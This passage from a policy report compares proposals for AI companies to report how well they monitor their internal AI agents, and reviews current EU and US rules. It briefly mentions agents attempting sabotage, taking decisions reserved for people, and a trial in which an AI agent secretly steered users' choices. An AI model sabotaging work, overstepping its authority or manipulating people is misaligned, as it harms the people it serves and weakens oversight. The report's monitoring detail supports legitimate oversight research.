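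### Three proposals for outside reporting

People outside an organisation may also depend on its review. Most current proposals concern AI companies whose own agents write code and run experiments, because a failure there could affect the public.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that companies report what share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the detection figures mean little otherwise.

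Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose two measures of review. One is the share of flaws planted across all agent activity that neither the monitors nor the people catch. The other is the total time from an agent's action to the repair. The 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues are broader, covering how far AI has automated AI research, how fast the field is moving and how well people oversee it.

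| What outsiders would learn | GovAI | Pistillo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of output monitored | Gaps count as misses in the detection test | Whether sampled output had human review |
| Effort | Not included | Not included | Share of researchers' time spent reviewing AI output |
| Detection of planted faults | A rate for each stage | One rate for the whole pipeline | Share of staged sabotage detected |
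| Delay | From attack to detection | From action to repair | Time until someone discovers a defect |
| Real failures | Not included | Cases where an agent took a decision reserved for people | Defects by level of oversight, and attempts at sabotage |

GovAI's stage-by-stage figures are better for finding a weakness, and Apollo's single rate is harder to present selectively. An outsider can calculate the single rate by multiplying the stage figures. If only 90% of the items in the invented pipeline went through the screen, the pipeline would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of defects. A company that published only its screen's 90% would seem much safer than it was.

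The two definitions of delay can also give very different results. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, GovAI's measure would give no more than 15 minutes and Apollo's more than two and a half hours. Apollo's measure is more useful when an agent can keep doing harm after someone has noticed it.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest having agents submit some deliberately flawed proposals, for example to start a large training run, and having the company report how many people overruled. They cite a trial in which participants chose an option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been told to favour it. A person's approval is weak evidence of human control if people nearly always agree with the agent.

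Only Chan and colleagues propose collecting real defects, so only their proposal could show whether good test results go with good outcomes. None of the three proposals includes the escalation fraction or queue utilisation. Leaving out the escalation fraction is reasonable, because it indicates little about safety without knowledge of the pipeline. The lack of utilisation is a greater loss, because a delay measure reveals reviewer overload only after the queue has grown.

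### What companies publish, and the case against disclosure

GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this kind of monitoring. Both have released the escalation figures discussed earlier. Anthropic also reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. For OpenAI, GovAI cites only the comparison with employees' reports described earlier.

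Apollo Research has planted failures in agent records to test the automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after them. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Companies have some good reasons to keep such figures private. Chan and colleagues warn that a breakdown of which attacks get through could help attackers, that reports of attempted sabotage could reveal specific vulnerabilities, and that time tracking raises privacy concerns among staff. They also expect companies with strong results to publish selectively. A company that looks harder for sabotage will probably find more of it, and could seem less safe than one that barely looks.

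These measures are also hard to compare across companies. One company may count a quick glance as human review while another requires a detailed audit, and they may define defects differently. A company can also raise its detection rate by planting easier defects, and a public ranking would reward it for doing so.

These objections apply to publishing detailed figures and league tables, but much less to showing them to an auditor or regulator. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals for the public. Totals would protect companies only if enough took part, because if only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Totals would also hide a single company with poor review. Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners to check the figures, and note that even the most extensive outside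 assessment so far had most of its decisive evidence redacted. A company could meet most of the objections by publishing how it tests its reviewers and the trend in its results, and showing the planted defects only to an examiner.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act, the frontier-AI laws of California and New York, and the best-known management standards do not require any of the four measures by name.

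The AI Act comes closest, but its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness, so a pipeline that checks ordinary software would usually fall outside them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article does not set a detection rate, a minimum review time or a limit on workload.

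The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system's operation, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is barely enough to establish a baseline, and too little for the two-year comparison of alarms and escaped defects described earlier.

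The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers could include all four measures in this monitoring, but the article does not specify which measures to use. The Commission must issue guidance, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates cover Articles 14 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but the monitoring it requires is meant to show compliance with the postponed rules, so there will be little to check before then. Systems already on the market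 by the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether human overseers remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. Planted defects would give more direct evidence, because a reviewer who accepts whatever the AI produces will miss them.

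Paul and Nandy (2026) turned the Act's technical requirements into 43 automatic checks in *Governance-as-Code*. For human oversight, these include whether reviewers have enough capacity for their queue and whether samples are large enough to detect a stated change. Those checks are the researchers' own interpretation, and the Act does not explicitly require them. Their example of why measurement needs to be continuous is a chatbot that gives financial advice. After a routine update to its source documents, the chatbot's rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody has to reassess it because the model itself has not changed.

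California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Both laws also require reports of serious safety incidents, which are a lagging measure. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific information about how far companies have handed review over to AI. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended mandatory reporting of how autonomously AI agents carry out research. Those reports would show how much work companies delegate but not how well anyone checks it.

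NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations measure and manage their risks. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a similar management process. Paul and Nandy point out that both describe what an organisation should do but leave the technical method open by design. A company could use the four measures to follow either one, though neither requires them.

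American law is more specific about some older kinds of checking. Pistillo and colleagues note that airport screeners must be tested with fake weapons, and that clinical laboratories must analyse samples with undisclosed contents or face sanctions.
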